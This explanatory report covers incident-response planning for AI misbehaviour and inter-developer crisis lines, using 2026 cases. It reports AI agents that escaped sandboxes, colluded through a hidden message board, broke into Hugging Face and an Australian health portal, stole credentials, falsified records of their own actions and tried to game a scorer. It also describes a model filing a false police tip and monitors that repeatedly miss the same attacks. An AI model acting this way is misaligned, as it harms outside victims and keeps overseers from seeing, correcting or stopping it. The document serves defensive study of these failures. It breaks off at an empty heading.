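# Planning the response to serious AI misbehaviour, and whether a crisis line between AI developers could work

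## What counts as serious AI misbehaviour, and what a response plan and a crisis line are for

Incident response is the work of noticing when something goes wrong with an organisation's computer systems, stopping it, repairing the damage and trying to learn from it. Banks, hospitals and governments have long practised it against hackers and computer viruses. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now also need it because an AI system can itself do something seriously harmful or deceptive that nobody at the company asked for. An incident-response plan is a written, rehearsed plan for who does what, with what authority and in what order, once someone suspects an incident. A crisis line, or hotline, is a standing, tested communication link that named parties keep for urgent warnings and questions. The best-known example is the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

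The companies most concerned are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers increasingly run models as agents, giving a model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, and letting it take many steps on its own. Much of this is internal deployment, where the developer uses the model inside the company, often before any public release. A model that can only answer questions may mislead its user, and an agent with access to other computers can also break into them.

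### Egregious misbehaviour

Egregious misbehaviour is conduct by an AI system that is gravely harmful or deceptive, that its developer did not authorise, and that a bad answer or ordinary bug would not explain. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a billing program. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to enter a supplier's server, and deletes the log entries that record the visit. Nobody asked the agent to break in, and the deletion is hard to explain as a mistake.

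Misuse is different because the harmful intention belongs to a person. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a thousand convincing letters from a fake bank, the developer can close the fraudster's account. Tech Policy Press (2024) considers a larger hypothetical case, in which a hostile group uses a frontier model to help with a cyberattack. The developer can block the users or, if nobody can identify them, restrict the model to vetted customers. These measures do little when no user asked for the harmful action.

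An ordinary malfunction can do as much damage as misbehaviour. For example, an agent told to clear out a folder might delete the wrong one because two folders have the same name, then report exactly what it did. The company may lose a year of records, but a bug caused the loss and the agent hid nothing.

Finally, a laboratory test result is evidence of what a model might do. For example, researchers build a simulated company network, let the model read that it will soon be replaced, and watch it copy itself to a simulated server. This is a reason to worry about the model, but it harms nobody. If the model reaches a real computer that belongs to someone else, the developer has an incident, whatever the test's designers intended.

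Developers often use a broader term, misalignment. OpenAI applies it to any behaviour that is not consistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The term covers both minor disobedience and break-ins, so a company still has to decide which cases are serious, and that decision can affect how it handles them and whether it discloses them. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI put one case from 2026 through a conventional security-incident process and disclosed it the next day, but regarded another as a further example of misalignment it had already documented. OpenAI did not disclose the second case, partly because the activity did not amount to a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

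Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The billing agent has misbehaved egregiously, but if its developer can still switch it off, nobody has lost control of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, defines loss of control more broadly, to include autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The framework is mainly about severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The harm from the billing agent is far below those figures. A response plan has to cover much less severe incidents too, and OpenAI describes its own AI Safety Incident Response Plan as broad in scope, covering a range of incident types.

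### What it means to catch a system

A system is caught when its developer holds evidence of the conduct that a sceptical outsider could examine, whether or not anyone was harmed. Server logs or a record of the commands the agent ran would count. An engineer's feeling that the agent has been acting oddly would not, though it may be a good reason to check the logs. The agent's own account would not be enough either, since the developer may be investigating it for deception. The standard is fairly high because a developer has commercial reasons to call an event a bug, and its rivals and critics may have reasons to call it something worse.

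In computer security, too, an event can count as an incident before it does any harm. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) take their definition of an incident from American law in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, laws or security policies. Under that definition, an agent that tries to get into the supplier's server has caused an incident even if a filter stops it.

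The first steps differ, though. If the agent got in, somebody outside the company is exposed, and the urgent jobs are to stop further damage and tell the supplier. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, guidance from a professional association for privacy specialists, puts dealing with the immediate damage first and pausing the system second. If the filter held, there may be no damage to stop, and evidence is what the company can most easily lose. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal that the blogger Xiyue posted in August 2026 to invite criticism, makes preserving evidence the first priority, before people settle on the explanation they prefer. Each is sound advice for the case it fits. A blocked attempt also raises the question of whether earlier attempts got through unnoticed.

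### The stages of incident response

Security teams commonly divide their work into six stages. IAPP keeps the sequence and adapts each stage to AI.

| Stage | After a break-in by hackers | After an AI failure, on IAPP's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Decide who may disconnect a server, and rehearse | Define terms and thresholds, rank foreseeable harms, assign roles, train staff |
| Detect | Notice a strange login and confirm that it is hostile | Monitor for the full range of harms, take reports from customers and partners, verify the incident |
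| Contain | Cut the affected machines off from the network | Deal with the immediate damage, then pause the system and use a temporary alternative |
| Remove the cause | Delete the malicious program and close the hole it came through | Withdraw the system, test a revised or replacement one for the same harm, check connected systems |
| Recover | Restore data from clean backups | Harden the revised model and measure its performance before using it again |
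| Learn | Write up the case and change the procedures | Record what happened and how people responded, and use the record in training |

Containment comes early because it is meant to stop a system from doing further harm before anyone fully understands what the system has done. The people who carry it out therefore act on partial knowledge and will sometimes switch off a system that had done nothing wrong, so they need to know beforehand that they are allowed to. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues include in an incident-response policy which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. They note that the leadership may keep the decision for itself where critical services are at stake.

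Preparation also includes setting severity levels, which determine in advance who gets called at night, what staff switch off and whom they tell. OpenAI has procedures for deciding whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. The first sign of an incident may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Severity levels are less settled across the industry. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that there is no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

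The 2012 edition of the NIST guide showed the stages of incident response as a circle, with lessons drawn at the end and used to prepare for the next incident. This suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually finish within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to share lessons as soon as staff identify them. An AI developer has a particular reason to do so, since other teams in the company may be using the suspect model that same afternoon. Nelson and colleagues have also replaced the circle with six functions: govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Improvement draws on all six.

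### How an AI incident differs from a break-in

Security teams will find some of this familiar, because human intruders also cover their tracks and computer viruses also spread by copying themselves. The main difference is that the company is investigating its own product, which may already be running inside the systems that investigators rely on.

Such a system may try to avoid discovery. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six case reports. According to NDTV, these included models that hid mistakes from users and an unreleased model that produced instructions to conceal cheating. OpenAI says these individual cases don't show how often such things happen, but it also plans for worse ones. The middle of its three capability tiers for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its chain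 of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. Responders would normally infer that a system has stopped misbehaving when they no longer see signs of it, but a model that can evade detection makes that inference less reliable.

A developer can also run thousands of copies of a trained model at once from its weights, the large file of numbers in which the model is stored. Stopping the copy that misbehaved leaves the others running, and because they share the same weights, they may well do the same in similar circumstances. Copies can also pass material to one another. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of agents in which one put files on the public internet and sent the link to the rest. If a developer has published the weights, it cannot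 recall them, and Tech Policy Press describes the containment tools available in that case as minimal or non-existent. Copying does help investigators, because they can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and watch what it does, although RAND cautions that models may operate differently in a test environment.

The cause of AI misbehaviour can also be harder to fix than the cause of a break-in. After a break-in, engineers can often find the faulty software, correct it and send the correction to every machine. A developer can likewise block the route an agent took by changing the stolen password or closing the connection. But the tendency to take such routes may come from training, for instance because the model was rewarded for finishing tasks by whatever means worked, and no single line of code contains that tendency. IAPP observes that the many layers of a modern AI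 system make it difficult to pinpoint where an error arose. The developer may have to retrain the model, which is much slower than patching software, and then confirm that the tendency is gone.

### What a crisis line does

Suppose a developer discovers at three in the morning that one of its agents has planted malicious code in a free software library that other AI companies download every day. An email to a rival's general address may go unread until the office opens, and then reach someone who has no authority to act and cannot check that the sender is genuine. If the agent has got into the developer's own network, it may be able to read or alter the email. A press statement reaches everyone at once, including people who would like to exploit the planted code, and lawyers will probably want to review it first. Neither is much use to an engineer who needs to ask, within minutes, which version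 of the library is affected.

Before an incident occurs, the parties to a crisis line name the people who will answer at any hour, agree how each side will prove its identity, and test the link regularly. They can also agree on triggers, the conditions that oblige or permit a party to send a warning, so that the person on duty does not have to justify the decision from scratch. Because the exchange is private and runs both ways, a sender can admit to being unsure and correct the message an hour later. However, the link does not make a warning credible, meaning that the receiver has good reason to believe and act on it, given the sender's possible motives to mislead. A company might well suspect a competitor that urges it to stop work.

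Writers use "hotline" for several different arrangements, all meant for urgent situations. A line between developers would connect technical staff at competing companies who can block an attack or switch off a model within the hour. A line between governments connects officials, partly to keep a state from mistaking an AI system's unauthorised attack for a deliberate act by another state. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) argued for a line between governments more than two years before the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

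An advice line for worried employees serves a person inside a company who has seen something troubling and wants to know whether it is serious and what to do next. It does not carry warnings between organisations. The proposal people usually mean is Kevin Frazier's article *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). There seems to be a need for such a line. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey of employees at frontier developers. Roughly half of the respondents were not confident that they could tell whether an observation was a serious cause for concern, and most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. The survey came from an organisation that supports whistleblowers, so it may have drawn the more worried employees.

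Parts of such a service already exist. AIWI, the organisation behind the survey, directs insiders to lawyers who work for free, and recommends getting advice even before raising a concern internally, because what an employee does first can determine which legal protections apply. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff make anonymous internal reports and forbids retaliation, but those reports go to the employer, and an employee who is unsure whether there is anything to report may prefer to ask an outsider first. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covers a different kind of hotline, on which AI agents are to report one another.

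Until recently, most of this planning was for a hypothetical event. In April 2026, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident should be escalated beyond the national level. A month later, Gruetzemacher (2026) wrote that very little work addressed what to do once a system was operating outside human control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems with no human directing them, which CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) called a shift "from theory to reality". Developers now had to decide which staff to call, what to switch off and whom to inform in a real incident. OpenAI runs exercises in which its teams work through possible scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash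 After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. American and Chinese officials have had an agreed channel since September, and someone must decide what it should be used for and who will answer it.

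## What developers did when their systems were caught in 2026

Four dates are enough to time a developer's response to an incident: when the incident happened, when the developer found out, when it told the victim and when the public heard. All four are public for three incidents from the summer of 2026. In two of them, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the third, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The record of these dates is less complete for break-ins by Anthropic models at three other organisations.

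| Incident | It happened | The developer found out | The developer told the victim | The public heard | Days to discovery, then to the victim, then to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9, 0, 1 |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government | 55, 29, 14 |
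| Anthropic model's false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October, first from the police | 72, 9, 2 |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | 30 July, from Anthropic | Three to four months in all for the earliest |

The Hugging Face gaps run from 11 July to OpenAI's own announcement.

In the two slow cases, most of the time passed before anyone at the developer knew about the incident. OpenAI took 55 days to notice and held its finding for another 29, so Australia heard after 84 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice and held its finding for another nine, so Philadelphia heard after 81. In all three fully dated cases, the victim told the public before the developer did, although Hugging Face was the only victim that had noticed the incident itself.

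### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software on its own. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. It left out the safeguards used in its public products to see everything the models could do.

The isolation had failed before the test began. In May, during training, agents started using an internal store of software packages as a message board for one another, and some of them reached the internet. On 26 May they wrote files to Hugging Face through other people's accounts, which is the earliest case OpenAI can confirm of its agents writing to an outside platform. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board at about that time, and also saw agents going online without permission. But OpenAI admits in *The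 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the next incident, in early July, did not know about the message board or what it meant.

OpenAI had two more chances to act before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity in the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and move around the network, but advised that the test could go on. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and told its manufacturer, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet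 again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The second description fits the June alarm better, because the tool worked and people looked into what it had found. Their decision is easier to understand because the test was designed to make models hack things, so they would have expected signs of hacking. But agents that were supposed to work alone were also talking to one another. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after the alarm. Because of how OpenAI handled the alarm internally, it did not stop the test for good until 19 July, 22 days after the alarm.

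Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never intended to release. The rest came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards.

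Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous system of AI agents, which the company had reported to law enforcement. Investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The investigators switched to an openly available model on their own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. They still did not know whose agents these were. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker might have been using a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an openly available one with no restrictions, but did not suggest that the attack might have come from a developer's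 own test.

OpenAI did not suspect itself either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the software store. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created an administrator account for themselves. This part of the incident took place inside OpenAI and did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

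OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered on 20 July, almost by accident, that they had been investigating two halves of the same incident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

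OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. The public disclosure still came five days after Hugging Face's own announcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the experimental model's family by 23 July, but it later found one more version of the model and shut it down on 29 July.

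### What the August reports established

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report. Three outside investigators published a joint report the same day. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Press accounts sometimes give the impression that the three published two separate reports.

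Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents coordinated others, and one sent hundreds of assignments. Agents sometimes recognised in their working notes that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

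Much of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents quickly worked out what the correct answers should look like, but assumed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer reached by cheating. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for answers. If the outside investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive. The scorer OpenAI used never made the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

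OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited the systems around them when their assigned tools did not work, and were sometimes rewarded for it. So other models with a similar training history may well have the same tendency, and OpenAI stopped work on models derived from the experimental one as well.

The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and the two reports are hard to reconcile on whether any attempts succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented in places what the agent had done, though always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, and an outsider deciding how far to trust a transcript would want to know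 which records the agents had not altered.

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and OpenAI gave them broader data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators said the text discloses every important removal. They acknowledged that the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that while drafting they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

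The bigger limitation is that the outside investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July and did not cover how OpenAI had investigated and responded. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. Hugging Face's announcement supports part of the chronology, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, though as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June and why they let the test continue. Better evidence may emerge, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

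OpenAI accepts part of the blame, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also claims that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but weak evidence, because OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail and knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also not have been enough on its own, since the people who received the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, let the test go on.

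METR has since said that in a full investigation of such an incident, investigators would need to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause, The Decoder reported. This could take weeks or months, and METR suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. The August report, published 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, was roughly such a first investigation.

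### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident came first, but OpenAI found it only because of Hugging Face. In June, a research team at OpenAI had an agent look into public spending on medicines. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it got around blocks and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

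After the July attack, OpenAI began a large review of what its models had been doing. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the review found activity on several Australian government websites. Visits to three others appeared normal. The best evidence on timing comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a day-by-day account based on those messages, reported that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. The review covered billions of agent runs, so the team may have found it somewhat earlier.

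OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September. The 84 days reported in headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* are counted from when the agent got in. For up to 55 of those days OpenAI did not know about the breach, which reflects badly on its monitoring but is a different failure from not reporting a known breach. It knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling the agency. The total is 83 days in Australian time, since the agent got in early on 19 June and the email arrived early on 10 September. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July, but the released documents support June.

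Poor internal handling is the most likely cause of the 29-day delay. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the company's protocols were not good enough. OpenAI presumably spent some of the time checking what the agent had done, but Services Australia, starting from a single email, confirmed the weakness in five days, including a weekend. OpenAI's new framework for reporting misalignment also explains little of the delay. Cases that affect an outside party go on its Slow Track, which may be why the six reports it published on 16 September left out the Medicare case. But that track governs when OpenAI publishes, and a company can tell the victim straight away while holding back a public report.

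Waiting was risky mainly because the agent had found a way into a government server, and anyone else who found it could have used it too. The portal stayed online until the evening of 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI had written up the case. The files the agent read were not very sensitive and have since become public.

The government was responsible for part of that time. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and nobody saw it until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff began checking the claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it, rated its impact low, informed the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email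 arrived. OpenAI first gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said that before then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained of OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. His complaint is fair for the 29 days, but the released messages show that the government later tried to control the timing too. On 18 September, after news of OpenAI's six reports, a minister's adviser worried that the company might publish this case as well. In a later text message, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without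 the government's consent. So the government chose at least some of the delay in the last fortnight. It had reasonable grounds, since officials were still going through server logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had told them.

### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. A review of transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three incidents, each at a different organisation. In each case a Claude model had gone onto the internet from a test environment run by an outside company, or while working with one, and gained unauthorised access. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Axios noted that in the weeks after the Hugging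 Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

Anthropic found these cases by going back over old records, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. This is much better than not looking, but the date of discovery depends on when somebody decides to look. A break-in from April can go unnoticed in a transcript until July without anyone hiding it. Discovery can be delayed further when an outside company runs the test, because its staff may see the problem first and the developer may learn of it only when they report it.

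The Philadelphia incident was much smaller. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less powerful models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as a possible witness, claiming to have seen a person who matched the description near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

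The false tip is a borderline case of egregious misbehaviour. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. This ordinary gap in the instructions explains why the model submitted the form, but it explains the invented witness less well. Anthropic also disclosed another case, in which a Claude model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

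Anthropic learned of the false tip on 28 September and stopped the automated testing that had produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police had the tip in their records but had no reason to look for it. They announced the incident before Anthropic's report appeared, saying they did so for transparency. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and put it at two months, though it was closer to three. Anthropic knew about the tip for only the last nine days of that period.

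Those nine days seem to have been partly processing time and partly a deliberate choice. Anthropic was preparing a report on several incidents at once. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported that the company had also notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. Telling everyone at about the same time is orderly, and the delay probably did no harm because the tip was already in a spam folder. Nine days would be hard to defend if a server had been left open to attack or detectives had been following up a false tip.

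### Tens of thousands of events

By late September, the reported number was much larger. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The number came from unnamed sources, who said it could grow much larger.

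The investigators counted much more than break-ins. The cases came from both internal tests and the real world, and included failed as well as successful attempts to get around restrictions. Some of the tests were deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases were not known to have caused any harm outside the company. The count therefore mixes real incidents with evidence about what a model might do, and does not represent tens of thousands of incidents as serious as the Hugging Face attack, which Altman described as the most severe case the company had seen.

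The number also depends a lot on how often developers run their models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. According to Mills, Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour leaves investigators with many cases to read.

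Some incidents did involve outsiders. OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and others tried to hack US government websites. OpenAI disclosed a number of such episodes in late September and paused training of its most capable models. Investigators had found the Medicare breach through the same kind of search, which requires picking out the few cases with a real victim from a very large number without one. Altman conceded that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

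## From the first alarm to containment

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to get from an alarm to the first step that would stop the agents. A response plan should shorten that delay by settling beforehand what people would otherwise argue about while the agents run.

The first hours should go roughly as follows. An alarm reaches a person on duty, who checks quickly for an innocent explanation, gives the event a severity level and secures a copy of the records. The level determines how much the responder switches off and which named person takes charge. In practice the steps overlap, and when an agent is moving fast the responder may have to contain it before grading the event.

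### The alarm and the first check

Since August, OpenAI has aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Responders must then pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported. If the two limits run one after the other, an agent could have up to an hour before it is paused, which is still much faster than the response in July. The rule also shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants the test to continue, because a responder who is still unsure after 30 minutes has to stop it.

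One real case suggests OpenAI can meet these limits. In September a model in a training run found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also replayed the July agents' recorded behaviour through its current monitoring, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not running this kind of monitoring in its cybersecurity tests at the time. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI ran it itself and nobody has published an independent check.

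Whoever receives an alert also has to judge it correctly. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework for AI developers, sorts alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives". In a benign positive, the monitoring correctly detects activity that the company has approved, such as a hired team's attempt to break into its network. OpenAI's staff treated the alarm of 27 June in much this way once they had traced it to a hacking test. The 30-minute rule might not have changed their decision, since they had an explanation. A stricter check would require staff to account for everything in the record, which in that case included the messages between agents.

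AI systems review almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI also separates cases in which someone may need to step in from those that researchers want to study, which makes sense because responders have to act within minutes, while research may take weeks. A flag at this stage proves little, since monitoring can flag legitimate activity. It can also miss problems, as OpenAI's customer guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns of both kinds of error.

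### Why one check is not enough

By late September developers were working through tens of thousands of events, most of them with no known victim. At that scale even a small error rate creates a lot of work. In an example with invented numbers, monitoring flags 20,000 events, 10 of them grave. A reviewer checks every event, catches 95% of the grave ones and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones. An equally accurate second reviewer then checks whatever the first passes on.

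| | Grave events | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the start | 10 | 19,990 |
| Left after the first check | About 10 (9.5 on average) | About 200 |
| Left after a second, independent check | About 9 | About 2 |

After one check, 210 events remain, and only about one in 20 of them is grave. If an investigator needs half a day for each, reviewing them all will take 105 working days. After two checks, 11 events remain, and the investigator can finish in just over a working week.

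This result assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Among harmless events, the second reviewer must be no more likely to flag those the first flagged than the rest, and the same must hold among grave events. This assumption often fails. Two reviewers who read the same misleading summary may well make the same mistake, and so may two copies of one AI model. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both mistake the same authorised test for an attack, about 100 harmless events remain beside the nine grave ones. If the second reviewer repeats all of them, the second check removes no false alarms.

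Repeated checks can be far from independent. Axios reports that Anthropic put 40 simulated attacks through ten trials of its monitoring, which caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If the trials had been independent, with even a one-in-four chance of catching each attack, only about two of the 40 would have escaped all ten. Repeating a check does little to catch the cases it tends to miss, so the second reviewer should work from different evidence. For example, if the first reviewer read the agent's transcript, the second could use network records kept by another team.

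Running two checks in a row also misses about one of the ten grave events. A developer that cannot accept this could run both checks on all 20,000 events and investigate anything that either one flags. That would catch almost all ten but produce about 400 false alarms. Rereading a random sample of the rejected events takes less work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI does this with 5% of the activity that its first automated screen lets through, although its most sensitive work skips that screen. A sample of this size is good for finding frequent mistakes, but it would probably miss a single grave event.

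False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. O'Brien and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen many false alarms expect the next one to be false too. Most alarms may indeed be harmless. Before the summer's incidents, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers as moderately severe, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. Many of these came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and none reached the top severity level. O'Brien and colleagues recommend several grades of alert, with a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for a shutdown.

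### Severity levels

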